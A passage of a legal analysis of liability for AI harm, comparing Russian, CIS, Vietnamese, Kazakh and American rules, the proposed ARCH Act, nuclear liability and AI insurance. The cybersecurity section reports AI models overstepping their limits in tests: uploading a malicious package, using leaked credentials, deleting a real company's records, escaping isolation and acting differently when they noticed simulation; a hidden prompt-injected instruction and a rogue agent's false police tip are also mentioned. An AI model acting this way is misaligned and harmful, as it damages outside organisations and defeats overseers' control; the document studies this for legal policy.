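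But this argument seems to cover almost every AI system. Izhaev and Kuteynikov, two legal scholars whom Kazantsev quotes, point out that AI ranges from robot vacuum cleaners to autonomous drones used as weapons. A robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route, but it is unlikely to do serious damage. Izhaev and Kuteynikov accept that driverless vehicles, drones and surgical robots can be sources of increased danger, and object only to treating all AI that way by default.

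Incomplete control is not enough to make an AI system a source of increased danger, since nobody fully controls a robot vacuum cleaner or a spam filter. The likelihood and severity of physical injury should matter more than how independently the software behaves.

A legislature could therefore limit the category to a list of high-risk systems. Firms would know in advance whether they needed insurance, but the list might omit something dangerous, as the EU's probably omits the pharmacy agent. Kazantsev endorses a refinement that could help: general-purpose AI would normally count as low-risk, but would become high-risk if someone adapted it for a high-risk product. A model that drafts a pharmacy's emails would then be low-risk until the integrator adapted it to edit prescriptions.

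Alternatively, courts could decide case by case which uses of AI are dangerous, as American courts do with abnormally dangerous activities. The 2010 definition already allows this because it covers activities as well as objects. A judge could find that changing doses without a pharmacist's approval is a dangerous activity and that sorting invoices is not, even if the same agent does both. This is more precise than a list, but a firm might not learn that it needed insurance until after someone had been hurt. It is probably best to list the clear cases and let courts add others.

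Although Article 1079 refers to "increased" danger, it does not appear to require that an activity be more dangerous than the one it replaces, since it covers cars however much safer they become. The chain therefore probably could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had reduced the danger, even if clerks get one dose in 10,000 wrong and the agent gets only one in 100,000 wrong. The chain might still object that it has to pay for every mistake by the agent but only for careless mistakes by a clerk, which gives it a reason to keep using the less reliable clerks. In practice the difference would be small, because most wrong doses from a clerk are careless and the employer pays for those.

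### The CIS model law

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, adopted the idea in a model law on AI in April 2025. According to UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025), a Belarusian computing institute drafted the text, which goes to national parliaments as a template for their own laws. The model law is not binding.

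Bogustov explains that victims of high-risk AI do not have to prove fault under Article 15 of the model law. Owners, developers and operators are jointly liable, and joint liability also applies when several AI technologies interact to cause harm. Article 36 calls for compulsory insurance of high-risk AI activities. Bogustov concludes that the model law in effect treats high-risk AI as a source of increased danger.

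Unlike Article 1079, which usually makes one keeper liable, the model law makes several parties answer for the same harm. If the pharmacy agent counted as high-risk, and "developer" included the firm that trained the model, the patients could collect the full $40 million from that firm. Compulsory insurance would help the patients if the developer had gone bankrupt or was in another country and hard to sue. The disadvantage is cost, because three firms might each have to insure against the same accident.

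Bogustov also uses the model law to answer scholars who want an entirely new system of liability for autonomous machines. Liability without fault, joint liability and compulsory insurance all existed before AI, so Bogustov argues that legislators need only adapt them. The argument is convincing about the legal tools, but it is harder to decide which firms they should apply to. Lawmakers in Vietnam changed their minds about that within three weeks.

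### What Vietnam kept

Vietnam's Civil Code applies its own version of the doctrine to "sources of extreme danger" such as motor vehicles, and allows other laws to add to the list. On 21 November 2025 the government presented a draft AI law that put damage from high-risk AI in this category. VietNamNet reported that under the draft, providers and operators might have had to pay even if they were not at fault.

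The National Assembly of Vietnam passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) on 10 December, and it took effect in March 2026. The final text does not call AI a source of increased danger. Article 29 covers high-risk systems that cause damage even though people managed and used them according to the rules. The deployer must compensate the victim, and may then ask the provider, the developer or others for reimbursement "if there is an agreement between the parties".

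So the legislators kept liability without fault for deployers but dropped it for providers. They also kept the Civil Code's exemptions for harm caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault and for force majeure or emergencies. An outsider who hijacks or illegally interferes with a system must pay for the harm, and a deployer or provider whose fault let the outsider in is jointly liable. That rule suits the case of the hidden instruction in a prescription better than Russia's rule on theft does, because it covers interference as well as seizure. The law encourages providers and deployers to buy insurance but does not require it.

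Conventus Law describes the result as making the party closest to the harm pay first. Developers are liable only if they were at fault, agreed to pay or are responsible on some other legal ground. Conventus Law compares this to product liability, but product liability usually starts with the manufacturer, at the other end of the supply chain.

Nong, in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the law provides only a general framework for liability and warns that fault is hard to prove when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its decision. This criticism is fair for lower-risk systems and for claims against developers, but less so for high-risk systems, because Article 29 makes the deployer pay without proof of fault. Nong suggests compulsory insurance or compensation funds, which would help victims when the deployer has too little money to compensate them.

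The pharmacy agent would probably fall under Article 29. Vietnam's definition of high-risk AI includes any system that can cause significant damage to life or health, although the Prime Minister also draws up an official list. But providers classify their own systems before release, so the integrator would make the first decision about whether its customer faced liability without fault, and it might sell more subscriptions by choosing a lower risk category. If the authorities notice that the category is wrong, they can order the integrator to reclassify the system.

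### Kazakhstan's reliance on the Civil Code

Kazakh members of parliament took part in the commission that approved the draft CIS model law in March 2025, according to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025). But Kazakhstan left the special liability rule out of its own AI law, which it passed that November. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) explains that compensation follows the general procedure in the Civil Code, which has no provisions written for autonomous AI.

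The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes everyone involved in creating or operating a system responsible according to their role, but it does not define "developer" or "integrator". It also classifies systems by autonomy, with the highest category covering systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel. This is a greater loss of control than the Russian definition's "cannot fully control", yet the law leaves special rules for such systems to other legislation.

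Khamidullina and Greshnikov, of the law firm AEQUITAS, think it would be virtually impossible to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault for harm caused by complex machine learning. They would hold developers strictly liable for flaws in a system's architecture. But the Civil Code helps victims more than their account suggests. Like Russia's, it generally requires whoever caused the harm to prove that they were not at fault. It also has an article on sources of increased danger, which a court could apply to AI without new legislation.

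### Why the developer may pay nothing

The table shows what the pharmacy patients could collect if each rule covered the agent, they made no other claim and nobody had insurance.

| Rule | Who pays without proof of fault | Patients recover |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Article 1079, with the chain as keeper | Pharmacy chain | $15 million |
| CIS model law | Developer, integrator and chain jointly | $40 million |
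| Vietnam's draft law | Integrator and chain | $17 million |
| Vietnam's final law | Pharmacy chain | $15 million |
| Kazakhstan's Civil Code, if a court applied the increased-danger rule | Pharmacy chain | $15 million |

The patients would have a much easier case under Article 1079 than in negligence, but each would receive only $750,000 of a $2 million loss. The firm that could pay the rest would not be part of the claim.

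A driver controls a car from minute to minute, so it makes sense to start with the driver or owner when assigning liability. The pharmacy chain has much less control over its agent, because the integrator set its permissions and the developer trained the model.

This also affects safety. Suppose better training would cost the developer $5 million and halve the 1% annual chance of such an accident at each of 1,000 similar pharmacy chains. It would prevent $200 million in expected harm every year. If only keepers pay, the developer saves nothing directly. No chain can lose more than its $15 million, so together the chains would save $75 million a year, and in theory they would pay extra for the safer model. But each would save only $75,000 a year, and a pharmacy would have difficulty finding out which model was safer.

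The chain can try to recover its payment from the other firms. In Russia it would generally have to show that they were responsible for the harm, so a second lawsuit would take up the question the patients had avoided. In Vietnam it would need an agreement, which a pharmacy on a standard subscription is unlikely to have. Even if the chain won, it could recover no more than the $15 million it had paid. The developer would not have to pay the other $25 million unless the patients sued it themselves.

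Kazantsev describes a version of the doctrine in which the owner of an AI system is responsible by default, but only until someone proves another party's fault. Kazantsev does not adopt this version for systems that threaten health, where the ranked list puts the customer and the developer ahead of the owner. Such a default would benefit the chain but could leave the patients worse off, because if the chain proved that the integrator was careless, the patients might be left with a defendant that has $2 million instead of one that has $15 million.

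Keeper liability still gives the patients an easily identifiable defendant that can buy insurance. They can also sue the developer separately under the ordinary fault rule.

French law offers one way to hold the maker liable under the doctrine itself. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, France's highest civil court accepted that the firm transporting them was not necessarily their keeper. Later decisions distinguished the keeper of a thing's use from the keeper of its structure, who was often the manufacturer. On that basis, the chain would answer for how it used the agent, and the developer for dangers inside the model. The patients would then have to find out which of these had caused the overwriting, whereas joint liability under the CIS model law would leave that question to the firms.

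## Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity in American law

Under the civil-law rules on sources of increased danger, the keeper usually pays, so the developer in the pharmacy case could escape liability. Under a similar rule in American common law, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" must pay for the physical harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting is the standard example. If training and releasing a frontier model also counted as abnormally dangerous, the developer would have to pay for such harm.

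The idea of holding AI companies strictly liable gained support in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, links this to a series of incidents with rogue agents, including one at Anthropic that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies hoping to make fortunes from AI. A court could adopt the rule only if frontier AI fits the existing legal tests, but a legislature could enact it by statute.

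### The two Restatement tests

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets out the test that most American courts use. It comes from section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary, and has six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
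- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not in common usage;
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge weighs the six factors together. An activity does not have to meet all of them, but meeting only one is not enough. Most courts first ask whether reasonable care can remove the risk, because if it can, negligence law can deal with the accidents.

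Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, applied this reasoning in 1990 to a railway tank car that had leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. Someone's carelessness with the car had caused the leak, so Posner held that the manufacturer that shipped the chemical was not strictly liable. He wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". By the same logic, a court would have to consider what a developer does with a frontier model, as well as what the model can do.

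Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two requirements. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) explains that the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer factors. A court that follows the Third Restatement must reject strict liability for any activity in common use.

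### How great is the danger?

Supporters of strict liability can point to the AI industry's own predictions. Kahn cites an Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers think a major incident is inevitable. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

Opponents can reply that nothing on that scale has happened, and that METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. But under the Second Restatement's comments, a fairly small probability suffices if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. The first two factors therefore favour strict liability for the most capable models. The evidence is mostly forecasts, however, whereas courts ruling on blasting had many actual accidents to go on.

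### Is frontier AI in common use?

Whether frontier AI counts as a common activity depends on whether the court considers using models or training them. Millions of people use AI models, but only a handful of companies can afford to train one at the frontier. Under the Second Restatement's comments, blasting is uncommon because few people do it, even though almost everyone uses the roads and buildings it makes possible. By that test, training a frontier model is uncommon too.

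The Third Restatement's comments are less helpful to supporters. They treat electricity supply as common because the wires reach nearly every home, even though a single company may run all the wires in a town. A developer could make the same argument about its models. Ramakrishnan (2026) adds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that more companies, including some outside the United States, will soon be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, which will make the activity harder to call uncommon.

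One reason for the common-usage rule is that the public tends to accept familiar risks. Henson replies that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. In a Pew survey, only 30% of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has hardly agreed to the risk that the same model will help a stranger make a biological weapon. This is a good reason to separate ordinary uses from catastrophic risks, but the Third Restatement's wording does not clearly let a court do so.

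### Place and value

Location does little to settle whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Blasting in a desert endangers fewer people than blasting in a city, but a model can cause harm wherever people can reach it. Supporters of the classification can therefore say that no location is safe, and opponents can say that a data centre is an entirely suitable place to train a model.

Opponents have a better argument when they point to the models' value, since the models that could help an attacker also help doctors diagnose illnesses and programmers repair security flaws. But builders have to pay for damage from blasting even though construction is valuable too.

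### Can reasonable care remove the risk?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests.

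In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

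Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The instructions could also have specified which systems were off limits. Both are ordinary precautions, so the incidents resemble Posner's leaking tank car, and negligence law could deal with them. Although several companies had such accidents, they may still have been avoidable, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held that tugboats without working radios were unseaworthy, although few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time.

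The models' behaviour is much harder to correct. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time. They did so only after noting that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in the real world.

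Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Under the Second Restatement's comments, it is enough that a risk remains after the company has taken all reasonable precautions, even if some conceivable precaution could remove it. Developers evidently cannot yet train this behaviour out of their models, so the remaining risk depends on whether they can contain it. In a test, good isolation and live monitoring might remove most of the risk. Containment is harder after release, when customers connect a model to their own systems. It is hardest when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

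These incidents are therefore better evidence for strict liability after release than during testing, even though they all happened in tests. They are also limited evidence of the kind of harm the doctrine covers, because the Anthropic incidents involved intrusions and lost data, which neither Restatement test clearly treats as physical harm. The assessment is also Anthropic's own, although METR has agreed to investigate independently.

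### Henson's health-management tool

Henson applied the six factors to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted which patients would cost the most, on the assumption that they were the sickest. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, partly because they had less access to it, so the software passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. A 2019 study led by Ziad Obermeyer found that if the software had chosen patients by how ill they were, the share of selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

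Henson concludes that using the software may be abnormally dangerous, but overstates the number of people affected. Henson takes the 28.8-percentage-point difference to mean that 28.8% of the study's 6,079 Black patients, or 1,750 people, may have missed out on care. But the percentages describe the make-up of the selected group, and the programme automatically selected only about the top 3% of patients by risk score, or roughly 1,490 of the 49,618 in the study. The shortfall was therefore closer to 430 people. Henson also assumes, purely for illustration, that one in ten of the 1,750 died.

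The argument about reasonable care is weak as well. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the software to predict health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the other 16% as a risk that care cannot remove, but it remained after only one correction. The manufacturer could have made that correction before selling the software, which suggests an ordinary negligence claim.

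Henson accepts that hospitals are the right place for such software and that its use is widespread. For AI, Henson would drop the factors on place and common usage and give more weight to whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. These changes would make the test easier to satisfy, but the need for them suggests that the existing test fits AI badly.

A frontier model is a stronger candidate for treatment as abnormally dangerous than Henson's example. The possible harm is far greater, few companies train such models, and nobody has found a fix as simple as changing what the software predicts.

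### The ARCH Act

A legislature does not have to satisfy either Restatement test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states that would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models caused and could not defend themselves by showing that a model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

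The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that develop, maintain or control a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task, such as language and planning, and is capable of catastrophic harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary, applies the 10^26 threshold to the model, but the bill applies it to the company. A company that had passed the threshold once would therefore be liable for a catastrophe caused by one of its smaller models, while a company that had built an equally dangerous model without ever passing the threshold would not be liable under the bill.

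Harm is catastrophic if it reaches any of four levels:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of any asset whose loss would be debilitating for the state.

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from all of a single developer's models over twelve months. Property damage is also added up over twelve months. The bill sets no figure for infrastructure, so courts would have to decide what "significant" means.

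Liability is joint and several along the "chain of development". If one frontier developer built the original model, a second trained it further and a third released the weights, victims could recover full damages from any of them. The companies would then divide the cost according to each one's contribution to the harm. The bill excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote and covers only companies that meet its definition of a frontier developer. If a small firm stripped the safeguards from a large developer's model, only the large developer could be liable under the bill.

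Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The bill has a special clause for developers that publish a model's weights, which would make them liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or its derivatives. The bill's general rule has no five-year limit and does not require foreseeability. The bill does not make clear whether the general rule also applies to published models. If courts applied only the special clause, developers that published their weights would have lighter liability than developers that kept them secret.

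The Act exempts integrators, deployers, distributors, cloud providers, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users, unless they are under common control with a frontier developer. The exemption covers only claims under the Act, so victims could still sue a deployer for negligence.

The bill also voids any contract that requires someone else to reimburse a frontier developer for its liability under the Act. Read literally, this would void liability insurance, because an insurer agrees to cover the developer's liability. The institute probably did not intend this, since its complaint is about contracts with customers and small suppliers. A state that adopted the bill should add an exception for insurers.

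Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury, and a developer could not force them into arbitration. A state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The Act would also cover harm in other states, as long as people could use the model in the state that passed the law. But it would not require developers to hold insurance or other assets, so victims of a very large catastrophe might win their case and still receive only part of what they were owed.

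### The pharmacy accident and the bill's purpose

The pharmacy patients could not use the ARCH Act, because 20 injuries is far below the threshold of 500 and their losses do not come from property damage. Reaching 500 injuries would take 25 accidents of the same size within twelve months, all involving one developer's models. If 1,000 similar pharmacy chains each had a 1% annual chance of an accident, there would be about ten accidents a year on average.

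Under this rule, a patient's right to compensation could oddly depend on how many strangers the developer's other models had injured that year. The common law has no such threshold, and someone who blasts rock must pay even if only one passer-by is hurt.

The patients would probably lose under the common-law rule too, because strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), noise and vibration from blasting frightened mother mink on a farm over two miles away into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the blasting company strictly liable, because blasting is considered dangerous due to flying debris and destructive shocks, not its effect on nervous animals. A court could likewise decide that frontier training is dangerous because of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a wrong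 dose from an ordering agent, which a read-only dose field would have prevented, is an ordinary software accident.

The bill is therefore meant to make developers consider very large losses when they decide what to build and release. Victims of smaller accidents would have to rely on other laws. The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would let the pharmacy patients sue the developer over a defective model, but they would have to prove the defect.

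### Benign uses and misuse

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that most uses of a frontier model are harmless or beneficial, and the developer often cannot tell which ones will lead to harm. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into cryptocurrency wallets, or sends email so efficiently that a criminal can distribute more malware. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan finds this implausible and thinks it would discourage useful products.

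Supporters could limit the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous. The answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. These abilities differ in degree, and defenders need them as much as attackers do. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law handles such cases better because it can weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits.

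The ARCH Act avoids this problem by defining the harm instead of the capability. The developer of the email model would pay nothing under the Act unless the consequences reached one of the four levels. If they did, it might have to pay for a catastrophe in which its model had done something ordinary. Arnold, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, would instead make AI developers and some deployers strictly liable for particular kinds of harm, namely attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold also suggests considering strict liability for developers when someone maliciously uses a stolen model or published weights. These categories would leave out some accidents that kill many people in other ways, but they would give developers a clearer idea of what to guard against.

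Deliberate misuse is also hard to bring under this doctrine. Under the Third Restatement, the relevant risk is the one that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and a terrorist is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to make sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. An Oregon court held in a firearms case that the danger must be inherent in the activity rather than come from improper use. A developer that sells access to its model would rely on these cases. The institute's leading example, an AI model that helps someone develop a biological weapon, therefore fits the doctrine less well than a model that escapes its developer's control.

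An Alaskan case suggests that a company could be strictly liable for harm caused by criminals who steal its model. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court still held the companies in charge of the site strictly liable. Storing a powerful model's weights may resemble storing explosives more than selling guns, because the company has chosen to keep something worth stealing and can guard it.

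### What caused the catastrophe?

It is usually easy to show that a blast broke a window, but it can be harder to show that a model caused a harm, because the model may be only one of many causes. Suppose a group makes a pathogen that kills 200 people, using a frontier model for one step and textbooks for the rest. Under the usual test, the victims' families would have to prove that the group would have failed without the model. The ARCH Act requires the model to have "caused" the harm but does not explain how courts should decide whether it did.

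Supporters can fairly reply that the same problem arises in negligence cases. Strict liability would at least remove the argument about whether the developer had been careful. The developer's records might also show what help the group received.

But the institute argues for the bill on the grounds that victims cannot prove what happens inside a developer's laboratory. That makes causation hard to prove as well as fault, and the bill does nothing about causation. It creates no special right to see the developer's records and no presumption of causation, both of which the European Union's new directive provides in some form. Victims would have to rely on the ordinary American rules for obtaining evidence, which are generous but slow and expensive. Adding the logging duty that Yao proposes would improve the bill considerably.

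### Prospects in the states and Congress

No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act by early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have limited developers' liability at close to the thresholds at which the ARCH Act would make it strict. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill's list of critical harms also included the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.

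Congress could also prevent states from adopting the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The final wording would determine whether the law displaced a state's strict liability rule.

Weil thinks courts could apply the existing doctrine without a new statute, and separately proposes punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse. But a court following the Third Restatement would have good grounds to refuse, because AI is so widely used and much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse. Under the Second Restatement, a claim over an escaped model has a better chance, provided the escape causes physical harm and did not simply result from a badly configured network.

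## What nuclear and chemical-plant law offers

The ARCH Act would make frontier developers pay for a catastrophe without requiring them to have the money. Before a reactor starts up, American nuclear law establishes who will pay for an accident and where the money will come from. European law on chemical sites doesn't cover payment, but its prevention rules go further than the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

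### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electric utilities were refusing to invest in nuclear plants without protection from catastrophic losses. The Act channels liability to the operator, whoever else contributed to the accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners of commercial reactors must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public and must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release. A family living near a plant therefore does not have to find out whether the owner, a contractor or a valve manufacturer was careless.

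The operator must also carry $500 million of insurance for each site. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the operator's licence if the cover is inadequate. The Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident, but each owner must show every year that it could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. If an owner defaults, the Commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. The pool can raise about $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor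 each year, so victims of the worst accidents might wait more than six years for all the money.

The industry's liability stops at $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress decides whether to provide more money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from. The government has promised only to consider paying, although some accounts describe it as the scheme's third layer.

The largest claims so far followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, but the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well the pool would work.

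### Can firms buy AI insurance now?

A legislature could copy the first layer by making AI insurance compulsory, as the CIS model law proposes for high-risk systems. But insurers would have to be willing to sell it, and many are now reducing their cover.

Most AI losses still fall under older policies that do not mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such "silent" cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

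Other insurers have begun to sell cover expressly for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which offered such cover. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance deteriorates, while Armilla, which in April 2025 launched a policy backed by Lloyd's of London, emphasises false outputs and wider AI liability. The study relied on what insurers say publicly, so its results probably overstate what they would pay.

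Trout and colleagues report that the new policies offer up to $50 million but are expensive and often narrow. That limit would be enough for the $40 million pharmacy accident if the policy covered it. However, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. Under that exclusion, the pharmacy chain's insurer would blame the developer's model for the overwriting, and the chain would blame the integrator's missing lock. Without good logs, it may be impossible to tell who is right.

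Insurers have a sound reason for wanting that exclusion. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 pharmacy chains, each with a 1% annual chance of a $40 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $400 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the chains use the same model and a single flaw causes every accident at once, the average is still $400 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $40 billion. The insurer would need far more capital to offer the same coverage. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, and Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem AI poses for insurance.

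Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. The lead author works for an AI insurance firm, so the forecast may be optimistic. For now, a law requiring $500 million of cover would demand ten times what the largest new policies offer.

### Industry pools, guarantee funds and public money

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could instead insure one another through a mutual insurer they own, like Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear plants against damage to their own sites. Developers that had to pay for a competitor's disaster would have a reason to inspect its precautions and the expertise to judge them. Those inspections would expose trade secrets to rivals, so the mutual would need independent staff.

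*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. It predicts that premiums would be high but affordable for the major developers, and argues that an insurer facing large enough losses would have to study how disasters might happen instead of waiting for claims. That argument is more convincing for a mutual with large reserves than for an insurer that could go bankrupt.

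A pool of this kind pays when a developer is liable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes" to compensate people who have little chance of winning a lawsuit because the harm was legally unforeseeable or the case would be too complex or expensive. The idea comes from schemes that protect customers when financial firms fail. The AI industry would at least partly fund the schemes, and ordinary liability would continue alongside them.

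Such a fund could compensate the patient poisoned by a well-designed agent's rare mistake. It could also be affordable: if ten pharmacy accidents a year cost $400 million, a 0.4% levy on an industry with $100 billion in revenue would cover them. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless firms the same rate, so the fund should charge more to firms with worse records and recover its payments from any firm it can show was at fault.

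Using public money is more controversial. Tran compares AI with the no-fault schemes for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines, which compensated people even in countries with weak courts. Governments could justify those schemes because vaccination benefits everyone, whereas AI companies develop their products mainly for profit. If the state covers the losses, the public bears the risk of products that enrich shareholders. Trout and colleagues reply that governments would have to help after a disaster anyway, so they should agree the terms beforehand and demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. This is a good argument for charging developers in advance, but a premium set too low would still be a subsidy.

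### Who pays for a $30 billion disaster?

Suppose a faulty update to one developer's model makes ordering agents overwrite doses at 750 pharmacy chains on the same day. Each accident injures 20 patients and costs $40 million, so the total is $30 billion. The law has a scheme like Price-Anderson, with these assumed rules:

- All claims go to the developer, and victims do not have to prove fault.
- The developer must have $500 million of insurance.
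- Ten frontier developers, including this one, each contribute up to $1 billion to a pool, plus a 5% surcharge.
- The 750 accidents count as one incident.
- The industry owes nothing beyond these amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | Ten developers, $1 billion each | $10 billion | $10.5 billion |
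| Surcharge | Ten developers, $50 million each | $0.5 billion | $11 billion |
| The state | Taxpayers, if the legislature agrees | $19 billion | $30 billion |

The developer that released the update pays $1.05 billion, or 3.5% of the loss. Its nine competitors together pay $9.45 billion. If the legislature refuses to help, each patient receives about $733,000 of a $2 million loss, slightly less than the patients in the original accident could collect from the pharmacy chain alone.

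The assumed contributions are already more than six times the nuclear ones. At the nuclear rate, ten developers could raise only about $1.7 billion, enough to cover 7% of the patients' losses. The nuclear pool is large because the operators of 95 reactors pay into it, and there are far fewer frontier developers.

The compensation available also depends heavily on what counts as one incident. If the law treated the 750 accidents as separate incidents, each with its own $500 million insurance limit, every claim would fall within the limit and the insurers would owe the full $30 billion. No insurer would sell such a policy without an annual limit. Nuclear law has a smaller version of this problem. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, with releases from three reactors, would have a limit of $47.8 billion, almost three times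 the limit for one reactor. Legislators writing an AI statute would have to decide whether harms from the same flaw count as one incident.

### The Seveso III Directive

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 is named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances, and has a lower and an upper tier. The lower tier starts at 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia, and the upper tier starts at 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 tonnes for ammonia.

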